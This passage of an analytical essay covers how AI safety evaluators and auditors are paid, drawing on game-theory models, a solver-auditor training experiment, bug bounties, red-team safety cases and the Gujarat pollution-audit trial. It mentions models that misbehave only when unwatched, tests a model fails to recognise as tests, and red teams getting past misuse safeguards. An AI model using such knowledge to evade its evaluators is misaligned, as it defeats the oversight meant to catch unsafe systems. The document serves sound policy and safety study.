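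In that example the prize is worth 100 per period and safety work costs 1. With a poor evaluator, a safe developer whose rival is unsafe loses the race and gets −1, while two unsafe developers get 30 each, so neither wants to be the only safe one. With a good evaluator, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival gets 39, and two unsafe developers get about 25 each. Safety is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so a good evaluator deters unsafe behaviour as well as catching it.

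The next table gives the evaluator's profit when the government's payment is 1.2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, good evaluator | Bounty, poor evaluator | Vigilant pay, good evaluator | Vigilant pay, poor evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good evaluator | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

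The bottom row matters most because it shows how a sensible developer behaves in the dilemma zone. Every developer that a good evaluator visits has already cleaned up, so an evaluator on a bounty catches no one and earns nothing, despite bearing the cost of good evaluation. Under vigilant pay, a good evaluator keeps its payment of 1.2 and a poor one loses it, so good evaluation is profitable as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1.

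The comparison is slightly unfair to bounties, because a bounty of 1.2 would not cover the cost of good evaluation even if every developer were unsafe. A bounty above 1.67 would, but that fixes the problem only in the middle row. No bounty, however large, pays an evaluator whose arrival is enough to remove all the faults, because none are left to find.

Bova and colleagues model evaluators and developers who copy higher-earning peers and occasionally experiment, to see where such a market would settle. In the dilemma zone, bounties leave the market with poor evaluators and unsafe developers. Vigilant pay produces many good evaluators, but some poor ones remain. If developers drift into being safe regardless of which evaluator visits, the top row applies, and a poor evaluator earns 1.2 while a good one earns 0.2. Evaluators then cut their costs, and unsafe behaviour can return. Vigilant pay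 therefore also weakens when developers are reliably safe, but more slowly than bounties do.

Bova and colleagues also average the effect on welfare over risks from 0 to 100% and speed advantages from 1 to 5. Welfare jumps once the payment exceeds 1 but falls if the payment is too high, because good evaluators then slow developers down even where speed is better for welfare in the model. A detection rate of about 0.6 works best for the same reason. A government that did all the evaluating itself, at the same detection rate, would end unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but would lose much more from slowing developers outside it.

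These welfare results need some caution because the basic model counts only the developers' own gains and losses. Under its assumptions, language models with an even chance of disaster and a fourfold speed advantage would fall outside the dilemma zone, so evaluation would mostly be a nuisance, a conclusion few regulators would accept. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefits of getting new AI capabilities early, evaluation improves welfare much more often. If the harms are large enough, they no longer worry about excessive regulation.

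The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), reports that mixing the two schemes only weakens the effect of vigilant pay. It also finds that shrinking the market to about 10 evaluators makes no difference, while shrinking it to about 10 developers weakens the benefits. Frontier AI has not many more than 10 developers, so the market with fewer developers is probably the relevant one.

### When missed faults stay hidden

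Vigilant pay requires the government to find out about missed faults, and the model assumes that it always does. For a safety property that no contract can specify, this comes close to assuming that the problem is already solved.

Suppose instead that a missed fault comes to light in time with probability m. In the bottom row of the table, a poor evaluator now keeps its payment g with probability 1 − m, while a good one earns g − 1. Being good pays only if

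g ≥ 1/m.

The payment has to be ten times the extra cost of good work if one missed fault in ten surfaces, and a hundred times if one in a hundred does. If missed faults never surface, vigilant pay, which penalises missed faults, is a flat fee. If they surface late, the scheme also has the limits of deferred pay and clawback.

Even these payments are low, because the developers are doing part of the government's work. They see that an evaluator is poor and respond by becoming unsafe, so every poor evaluator has a fault to miss. If developers could not tell the two kinds apart, good and poor evaluators would face the same q, and a poor evaluator would usually get away with it simply because the system happened to be safe. The payment would then have to be at least

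1 / (q × m × detection rate).

With q = 0.1, m = 0.1 and a detection rate of 0.6, that is 167 instead of 10. Vigilant pay is cheapest when developers are quick to exploit a bad evaluator.

An evaluator can also cheat easily by reporting every system as unsafe, because it then never misses a fault and never loses its pay. Bova and colleagues exclude this by assuming that evaluators catch only developers who really are unsafe. They worry that bounties would tempt evaluators to fake or exaggerate faults, but vigilant pay also needs protection against false alarms. The government could accept a report of "unsafe" only if it includes a demonstration that others can reproduce. It could also run a proxy test after each report and refuse to pay when the test contradicts the report, but this brings back the pay-if-correct contract and its costs.

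Vigilant pay therefore suits some safety questions much better than others. If an evaluator approves a model's safeguards against misuse and somebody publishes a way round them the following week, everyone can see what the evaluator missed. But nobody may ever discover that an approved model misbehaves when it isn't being watched.

Bova and colleagues point out that evaluators may not want to run a business that one missed fault could ruin, so the government may have to pay them extra to take part. They also warn against creating bounties by accident, for example through a rating system that helps evaluators win future work by giving them high marks for exposing unsafe developers.

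### Harsher penalties, fewer audits

Bounties fail completely in Bova's model because developers see the evaluator's quality before they act. If each side must choose without seeing the other's choice, a bounty still has some effect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of this kind between two AI models. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to send each answer for a more expensive check.

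The solver gives an aligned answer with probability p. A misaligned answer, such as a confident guess, brings it an extra benefit Ω, because ordinary training tends to reward answers that sound persuasive. If the auditor sends a misaligned answer for checking, the solver's reward falls by D. The auditor earns R for a catch, pays X for a false alarm, and pays A for every audit. Its expected reward from auditing an answer is

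(1 − p)R − pX − A.

If this is positive the auditor always audits, and if it is negative the auditor never does. Neither situation can last, because constant auditing makes the solver behave (as long as D exceeds Ω) and no auditing lets it misbehave. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side is indifferent between its two options:

p = (R − A)/(R + X), and the audit rate is Ω/D.

With a catch reward of 10, an audit cost of 1 and a false-alarm cost of 2, the solver is aligned (10 − 1)/(10 + 2) = 75% of the time. At that rate, the auditor breaks even, because each audit on average earns 2.5 from catches and loses 1.5 to false alarms and 1 to effort.

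The solver's penalty D affects only how often the auditor audits. It does not appear in the formula for alignment. The next table shows the effect of a harsher penalty when Ω is 2.

| Solver's loss when caught (D) | Share of answers audited | Share of answers aligned | Misaligned answers that escape audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 25% | 75% | 18.8% |
| 20 | 10% | 75% | 22.5% |

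Harsher penalties leave the solver exactly as misaligned as before and let more of its bad answers through. The added risk gives the solver a reason to misbehave less, but if it did, auditing would no longer be worthwhile. The auditor therefore audits less, until the solver is again indifferent between misbehaving and behaving well. This is an old result in the study of crime, and Agarwal and colleagues cite George Tsebelis's 1990 paper *Penalty has no impact on crime*.

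The principal has to change the auditor's rewards to make the solver safer. Doubling the catch reward to 20 raises the alignment rate to 86%, and making audits free raises it to 83%. A regulator who fines developers for unsafe systems and pays evaluators by bounty should expect something similar. Raising the fines could just lead to fewer investigations.

This conclusion depends on the auditor being free to choose how often to audit. If the principal fixes the audit rate in advance, a rate slightly over 50% is enough to keep the solver always aligned when the penalty is 4, and slightly over 10% is enough when the penalty is 20. Harsh penalties then save money on audits, which is the usual argument for them. They also matter when the check is unreliable. If it flags 70% of misaligned answers and 30% of aligned ones, being misaligned raises the chance of punishment by only 0.4. With a penalty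 of 4, misbehaving then adds an expected loss of 1.6 even if the auditor audits everything, which is less than the solver gains by it.

The principal would like a solver that is always aligned and an auditor that never has to audit. With fixed rewards this cannot be an equilibrium, because the solver would start to misbehave once auditing stopped. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the mixed equilibrium is not generally stable, so models that learn gradually may never settle there. They conclude that the principal should keep changing the rewards during training.

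### Training both sides

They tested this on a coding task with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small open-weight model. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor could write one test that it predicted the program would fail, or let the program pass. In each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the two models, trained the models for a while and measured the results on other problems. It favoured sets that had done well recently but kept trying those whose performance was uncertain.

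The controller's own goal assigned a score of 1 to a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 to a wrong program that the auditor caught and 0.1 to declining to answer. A false alarm scored −0.3 and an undetected wrong program scored −1. Agarwal and colleagues call any wrong program a hallucination, whether or not the auditor catches it.

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
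|---|---|
| Before the adaptive training | 61.9% |
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, the set on which the controller's options were based | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards for correctness only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The reduction is 52% compared with the best alternative. All the methods used the same number of training steps, though running the auditor required additional resources. When the solver trained alone and received some reward for declining, it ended up declining almost everything.

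Part of the improvement comes from answering less often. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, the adaptively trained solver gave wrong programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the solver trained with fixed correctness rewards. But it solved fewer problems overall, and it scored worse on the controller's goal than the original model because it declined too often. It had learned how cautious to be on one set of problems, and that level of caution was wrong for this one. Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences could be luck.

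The experiment shows that changing the rewards can help when somebody can check the answers. It provides much less evidence about properties that no contract can specify, because both the rewards and the controller relied on tests that came with the coding problems and determined whether a program was correct. A regulator who had such tests for safety could write safety into the contract.

An auditor of this kind also differs from a hired evaluator in that it receives a training reward instead of money. A training reward is a number that makes some behaviour more or less likely. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in this sense, without claiming that the models think about rewards. Because the reward can be negative, limited liability, which caused all of the rent in the earlier examples, need not apply. The training method in the experiment compares the rewards of several responses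 to the same prompt, so subtracting the same amount from every reward would make no difference. A developer training its own auditor can therefore penalise missed faults and false alarms as heavily as it likes. But a company that sells the trained auditor's services still wants money, so a regulator hiring that company faces limited liability again.

### Bounties and red teams in practice

Software companies have long paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when Google raised its rewards in July 2024. The maximum reward for flaws in Google's most sensitive services (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. The data cover 957 flaws that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024.

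Reports of genuine flaws rose by about 13 a month, or 37%. This could partly reflect an existing trend, and a test for a sudden jump in July 2024 was inconclusive. The evidence is better for the most valuable flaws. Tier 0 reports rose by three a month, and the jump was statistically significant. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose 211%, from 1.5 a month to 4.7, while the average reward for them rose 157%, from about $5,100 to $13,000. Reports of high or critical severity flaws rose much less relative to pay, increasing 55% when their average reward rose 230%.

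After the rewards rose, experienced participants found more of the valuable flaws. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws by chance and hardly respond to money, while a few professionals go where the pay is best. There was no significant change in Google programmes that had not raised their rewards. Still, Wang and colleagues cannot rule out that something else at the time explains the results, and their data include few top-tier flaws.

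So bounties can buy more and better searching, at least for six months. But Google is a favourable case, because its reviewers can usually reproduce a security flaw, so the company can contract on what it buys. The study also doesn't show that Google's software ran out of flaws or that its programmers became more careful, so it doesn't test whether a bounty reduces its own effectiveness. A bounty programme also reveals little about systems in which nobody finds anything, because participants who searched for a month and participants who never looked both submit nothing.

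A bounty also attracts bad reports. Most reports to Google lead to no fix, and in 2025 people began using AI to write large numbers of worthless ones, which came close to overwhelming the reviewers in some programmes. In the solver-auditor game, this means the false-alarm cost X is nearly zero for the sender, while the reviewer spends time checking the report. A small deposit, refunded if the report was made in good faith, would shift some of the cost back to the sender.

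A developer who wants to show that its safeguards work has to know that people who found no way past them were really trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could arrange this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's hypothetical example, the developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to get past the safeguards and obtain help with a list of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each member gets fulfilled in a given time and uses this to estimate how much effort a real attacker would need.

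The red team has two groups. Contractors receive a flat wage, plus a bonus for adding to the estimated risk, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the others. Members of the public receive money only for requests they get fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues say that no one on the red team should own shares in the developer. Share ownership is one of several conflicts of interest that can arise from who pays.

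Unlike bounties, the wage keeps contractors available when there is little left to find. As the safeguards improve, people paid only for success will leave, and successful attacks will become rarer partly because fewer people are attempting them. A developer that relied on bounties alone could mistake their departure for safety. But the wage does not make the contractors work, and the bonus gives them little incentive when success is unlikely. The threat of dismissal works only if somebody does better than the rest. If every contractor finds nothing, the developer can't tell which of them tried, so they could all reduce their effort without being caught.

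Clymer and colleagues also consider how to stop people from submitting guesses. The developer could penalise each wrong submission heavily, or allow one submission every five minutes without a penalty. They choose the second method for their example, although it makes the red team's task easier than a real attacker's. All of this is a proposal that they do not report trying.

### Findings that evaluators keep to themselves

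An evaluator may suspect a fault long before it can prove one. For example, an analyst who reads a strange transcript might become convinced that a model has a hidden tendency months before the team can produce a repeatable demonstration. The regulator would want to hear about the transcript at once, but the evaluator may be better off saying nothing.

*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) studies this problem for research projects in general. In a search for faults, a promising project would be a system with many faults, and a success would be a demonstrated fault, which the principal can pay for. In each period, the agent either works at a cost of 1 or secretly does nothing. In Li's main example, the project is promising with probability 3/4. Each period of work brings success with probability 1/2 if the project is promising and 1/10 if it is not. If the project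 is promising, each period of work also has a 1/10 chance of producing a private finding, like the transcript, which proves to the agent that the project is promising.

If the principal could see findings too, the best contract would offer a bonus of 3.68 for success in any of the first three periods. After a finding, it would cut the bonus to 2, which is enough to make an agent work once they know the chance of success is 50%.

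When only the agent sees the finding, this contract gives it an incentive to hide the finding and keep working for 3.68. Li proves that the principal can do no better than ignore reports and announce a schedule of bonuses in advance. In the example, the bonus is 3.57 in the first period, 3.61 in the second, 3.68 in the third and 2 after that. An agent without a finding stops after the third period, and one with a finding continues until it succeeds.

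A finding is worth more when it comes early, because the agent learns from it that the remaining high bonuses are well worth working for. This prospect gives the agent an extra reason to work in the first period, so the bonus can start slightly lower and then rise. By the third period, there are no high bonuses left to look forward to.

The same schedule is still optimal when the agent can prove any finding it chooses to reveal, for example by handing over the transcript. The agent then cannot invent a finding, but it can still hide one. A regulator who asks for saved transcripts and logs therefore gains nothing in this model unless it can also search them itself.

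An evaluator may also find evidence that a system has few faults. Li finds that the agent gains nothing by hiding such evidence if further work would then be a waste and the agent becomes more optimistic as it works without finding any. The bonus is too small to justify more work on a system with few faults, so the agent is willing to stop. An evaluator on a monthly fee would have a reason to hide the evidence, because reporting it would end the fee.

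In all these cases the agent reveals a success immediately, but an evaluator with a working demonstration could hold it back until the bounty rises. Li shows that if neither side minds waiting, and the principal has fixed how long an agent without a finding should work, at least one optimal bounty schedule never rises. This is awkward for a regulator, who needs to raise bounties as systems become safer. If evaluators expect the increases, they will save their best findings for later while an unsafe system stays in use. Google had hardly changed the rewards in this programme since 2013, so participants probably had little reason to wait for the 2024 increase. Li's model has only one agent, but when several people are looking for the same faults, holding back is less attractive because someone else may claim the reward first.

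## Who chooses the evaluator and where the money comes from

So far, only the principal has paid the evaluator. A developer often also has something to offer, such as a fee, more work next year or shares in the company. Let B be the value of that offer to the evaluator, and suppose the evaluator gets it for every "safe" report, whatever the proxy test then shows.

### What a side payment buys

In the worked example (q = 0.1, h = 0.7, f = 0.3 and an investigation cost of 10, with money in units of $10,000), the cheapest contract pays 94.4 for a confirmed "safe" and 183.3 for a confirmed "unsafe". Honest work and guessing are equally profitable at those payments. As with the fee for "safe" reports described earlier, an evaluator who always writes "safe" collects the side payment B more often than one who works honestly, so even a small B is enough to stop the investigation.

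A small side payment doesn't make the evaluator lie, though. An evaluator that has found a system unsafe can expect 0.7 × 183.3 = 128.3 for reporting the danger and 0.3 × 94.4 + B = 28.3 + B for hiding it, so hiding it pays only if B exceeds 100, or $1 million. A developer can buy a clean report for much less from an evaluator that hasn't looked, and then there is no damaging finding that could leak later.

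To get the evaluator to investigate again, the regulator has to satisfy

q[h·tU − (1 − h)tS − B] ≥ c.

If tS stays the same, tU must rise by B/h, which is about 1.43 times the side payment. For B = 20, tU rises from 183.3 to 211.9. The evaluator then investigates and reports honestly. The regulator's expected payment rises by qB = 2, because it pays the larger prize only when the evaluator finds danger and the test confirms it. The developer spends 18 on average, because it pays for every "safe" report. A regulator that knows the size of the side payment can therefore outbid the developer cheaply when failures are rare.

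The regulator usually won't know the size of the side payment. If it raises tU to 211.9 and there is no side payment, an evaluator who always writes "unsafe" earns 72.0, more than the 64.3 that honest work earns after its cost. For the contract to work for every side payment from zero to B, the regulator has to raise tS by 0.75B and tU by 1.75B.

| Side payment B | Expected pay if the regulator knows B | Expected pay if it knows only that B is the maximum | Prize for a confirmed "unsafe" if it knows only the maximum |
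|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 183 |
| 20 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 218 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 131.8 | 358 |
| 1,000 | 172.3 | 667.3 | 1,933 |

A side payment need not come from the developer's own money. Suppose the regulator pays every bill but lets the developer choose the evaluator, and each contract is worth 62.3 to the evaluator after costs. If an "unsafe" report would lose it the next two contracts, the side payment B is 124.7, and the evaluator would hide a danger it had already found. The rent that motivates the evaluator to investigate also gives it a reason to please whoever awards the contracts, so having the regulator pay is not enough if the developer still chooses the evaluator.

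### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on removing this conflict of interest comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm that the plant chooses and pays. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. Audit teams need recertification every two years, no firm may audit a plant more than three years running, and the regulator can decertify an auditor that files false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for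 an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned an auditor to each of 233 plants and paid the auditors from a central pool, at first a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors.

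Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings, or "back-checks", at some plants that had hired their own auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit, while the back-checks put 59% over it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

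Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants randomly assigned to it. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the change did not come from better auditors joining the scheme, or from auditors feeling richer or knowing that researchers were studying them. Any of those would have affected a firm's work at all its plants.

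About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of it. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern fits the way the regulator punishes plants. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for readings under one and a half times the limit. The estimated fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants that had hired their own auditors, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at about $7,300 per plant and the costs at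 $1,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### What the experiment can separate

Each plant got either the whole package or none of it, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks each contributed. Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too small to test the parts separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors could take higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it, and would still want a reputation for leniency if they were checked but not randomly assigned.

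The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling season by season, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no such jump at the other plants. That suggests the bonus mattered, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if the colleges had recently checked their work at such a plant, perhaps because they realised that checks were possible there too.

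The bonus alone could not have covered the cost of honest work. The researchers estimated that an auditor spent about 26,000 rupees to visit a plant and take and analyse the samples, but the best and worst pay differed by only 17,500. An auditor that cared only about that year's money would have saved more by inventing the numbers than it could lose. Reporting had also improved in the first year, before there was any bonus. Auditors may have feared losing their certificates or their places in the scheme, or some may have preferred to do the job once the fee covered it.

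### How far the lesson carries over

A back-check works well on pollution because a second person can test the same pipe with the same instrument ten days later and compare the reading with a legal limit. No such instrument exists for detecting whether a model misbehaves when nobody is watching, so an accuracy bonus based on a second AI evaluation would have the weaknesses of any contract based on a noisy test.

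Random assignment and central payment don't have this limitation, because they work by reducing B, which a regulator can do without measuring safety. An AI regulator could therefore copy these parts of the Gujarat package most directly, though the experiment can't show how well they work without checks.

Copying them would still be awkward. In the first year, 42 audit firms were active in the experiment, and each plant took only a few days to audit. There are far fewer frontier AI developers and few evaluators qualified to examine them. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly, as in financial auditing. A regulator could assign an AI evaluator to a developer for three years and then assign a different one, provided the developer couldn't shorten or renew the term.

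The Gujarat auditors also arranged their visits with the plants in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day, whereas the back-checkers came unannounced. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of an unannounced visit would be a test that the model doesn't recognise as a test, and choosing the evaluator more carefully doesn't provide one.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

Some AI evaluators work for governments. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government, and the European Commission hires outside groups by tender, as in FAR.AI's three-year contract. The developer doesn't control the money, but it may still control access to its models. An evaluator that hopes for early access to a developer's next model has a reason not to upset the developer, even if taxpayers pay all its staff.

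Philanthropy pays for much of the work outside government, though an organisation's funding can be mixed. AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. Its funders include the philanthropic organisations Coefficient Giving and Halcyon Futures, the nonprofit Fathom, and the AI Underwriting Company (Fortune, 2026). AVERI has also received donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried". Staff donations are less worrying than company money because the company can't withdraw them after a bad report. Partnership on AI recommends that funders build up independent assurance, especially in nonprofits.

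Philanthropic money also creates a conflict of interest. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 model was new, points out that the donors behind many prominent evaluators also fund groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations. It also argues that media attention goes to frightening results about model capabilities. For an evaluator that depends on donations and publicity, that attention is a reward outside the contract for reporting "unsafe", and it distorts the contract's incentives just as a payment for reporting "safe" does. Developers may welcome such results too, because evidence that a model is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful.

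Leicht proposes that government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the evaluation business hire for-profit evaluators that are less attached to a cause. Commercial evaluators have had conflicts of interest too. Dan Hendrycks helped draft California's AI safety bill SB 1047 while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. He eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some support because of it.

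Developers also pay evaluators, in money or in kind. OpenAI covered the computing bill for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and the AI labs that agreed in early December to hire external auditors will presumably pay them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. In the side-payment example, this secrecy means the regulator knows only that B could be large.

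*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit, modelled on the board that oversees US company auditors, to oversee AI auditors and have the power to revoke their accreditation.

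Disclosure saves the regulator money, even though it does not reduce the side payment. If B is 100, a regulator that knows this can restore honest work for an expected 82.3 per job, while one that knows only the upper limit has to pay 131.8. Standard terms and cooling-off periods do more because they reduce B. The recommendations are less specific about how to reward an auditor for being right, and several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations whose income would depend on how this is done.

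### Licensed private verifiers

US lawmakers have been considering a system in which the government licenses private firms, called independent verification organisations, to examine AI developers. The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has separate rules for two kinds of outside examination.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own published safety frameworks. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results.

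The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which they choose themselves. The verifier judges whether the company's safety measures are good enough, which is closer to judging whether a system is safe. It reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and must alert the government within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill leaves rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and its section on verification has no rule on pay.

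The ban on results-based pay for compliance auditors would outlaw the most blatant kind of side payment, an explicit fee for a clean report. Read literally, it would also stop a developer from offering a pay-if-correct contract. Auditors would be left with a flat fee and the hope of being hired again, which the ban does not address.

The main threat to verifiers is losing their licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models that a verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Like the vigilant incentives described earlier, this penalises missed faults only if they come to light. The U.S. House of Representatives text helps a little by letting the Under Secretary back-check a verifier's findings by ordering extra assessments to reproduce them. But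 it also shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so they would risk very little money. A claimant could sue only for death or serious injury caused by a verifier's wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

The bill has not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two co-sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

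States have tried similar ideas. California's SB 813 would have given developers protection from lawsuits if they met a private verifier's standards, but the bill failed this session, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut enacted a pilot this spring that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model. The federal bill would stop states from imposing new auditing or verification duties on developers for catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

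*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under all these schemes. This conflict of interest is worse when a certificate protects the company in court, because the company would give up more to get one.

Supporters reply that a verifier answers to the government as well as to its client. Fathom, which helped to develop the model, stresses that the government licenses competing verifiers and can revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the advantage is that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard are separate. A Fortune (2026) commentary compares the model with aircraft testing and drug approval, where the manufacturer doesn't make the final decision. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, another supporter's article,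 published in the Washington Examiner, likens verification to an independent crash test rather than an audit of whether a company kept its promises.

These replies are reasons to prefer outside testing to none, but they don't answer the objection about who chooses the evaluator. Gujarat's auditors also competed, were separate from both the plants and the regulator, and could lose their certification. Because the plants chose among them, they competed by being cheap and lenient. The federal bill would give its regulator better tools than Gujarat's had before the experiment, including the power to order repeat assessments. There would also be far fewer verifiers, so each would have more of a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but add that recent US history suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

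The simplest fix would be for the Under Secretary to assign the verifiers and pay them from fees on developers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of a public register. But under the bill the developer "shall retain" a verifier, so letting the Under Secretary choose would probably require Congress to amend it.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own capital. The Institute for Law and AI adds that insurers want to reduce risks to offer cheaper policies and to limit losses on policies already sold. An insurer that hired the evaluator would therefore have good reason to want accurate findings.

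It would still have to hire an evaluator. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, so they can't price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security. An insurer also has little reason to care about losses above its policy limit, or about harms that no court will ever trace to the model. Insurance therefore works best for failures that are frequent, visible and moderate in size, and most of the catastrophic risks covered by the federal bill are none of these.

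### Cash or shares for a developer's own evaluators

Some of the people who judge whether a model is safe work for the company that built it, and AI companies pay much of their staff's salaries in shares. Those shares will probably lose value if the company delays or cancels a release. An employee with $5 million in shares who expects an "unsafe" finding to cut the share price by a fifth stands to lose $1 million by reporting it. That loss corresponds to a B of 100, the point at which hiding a danger becomes profitable in the worked example.

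One proposal is to pay these employees entirely in cash. The cost would be modest, because they are a small part of the workforce. Suppose a company employs 20 of them on packages worth $850,000 a year each, two-thirds of it in shares. Replacing the shares would take about $11 million a year in cash, but the company would no longer have to grant those shares. Employees who already owned shares would also have to sell them, or the conflict of interest would remain.

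The main objection is that shares make a warning more convincing, because colleagues have good reason to believe an evaluator who could lose a lot of money by raising it. Evaluators with the usual pay package also remain ordinary members of staff, and colleagues may accept bad news more readily from them than from a separate group of cash-paid inspectors. This could matter a great deal in a company with no fixed rule for responding to a bad evaluation result, because somebody then has to persuade the executives to act.

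But a stake that makes alarms more believable also makes them rarer, and it makes silence harder to interpret. If an evaluator with a large shareholding says that a model is safe, executives can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing, decided not to look hard or kept quiet. In the worked example nine reports in ten are "safe", so paying in shares would make the rare alarm more credible but most reports less so. A company can also make alarms effective without relying on anyone's personal sacrifice, by committing in advance to delay a release after a specified finding, and it then has little reason to pay evaluators in shares.
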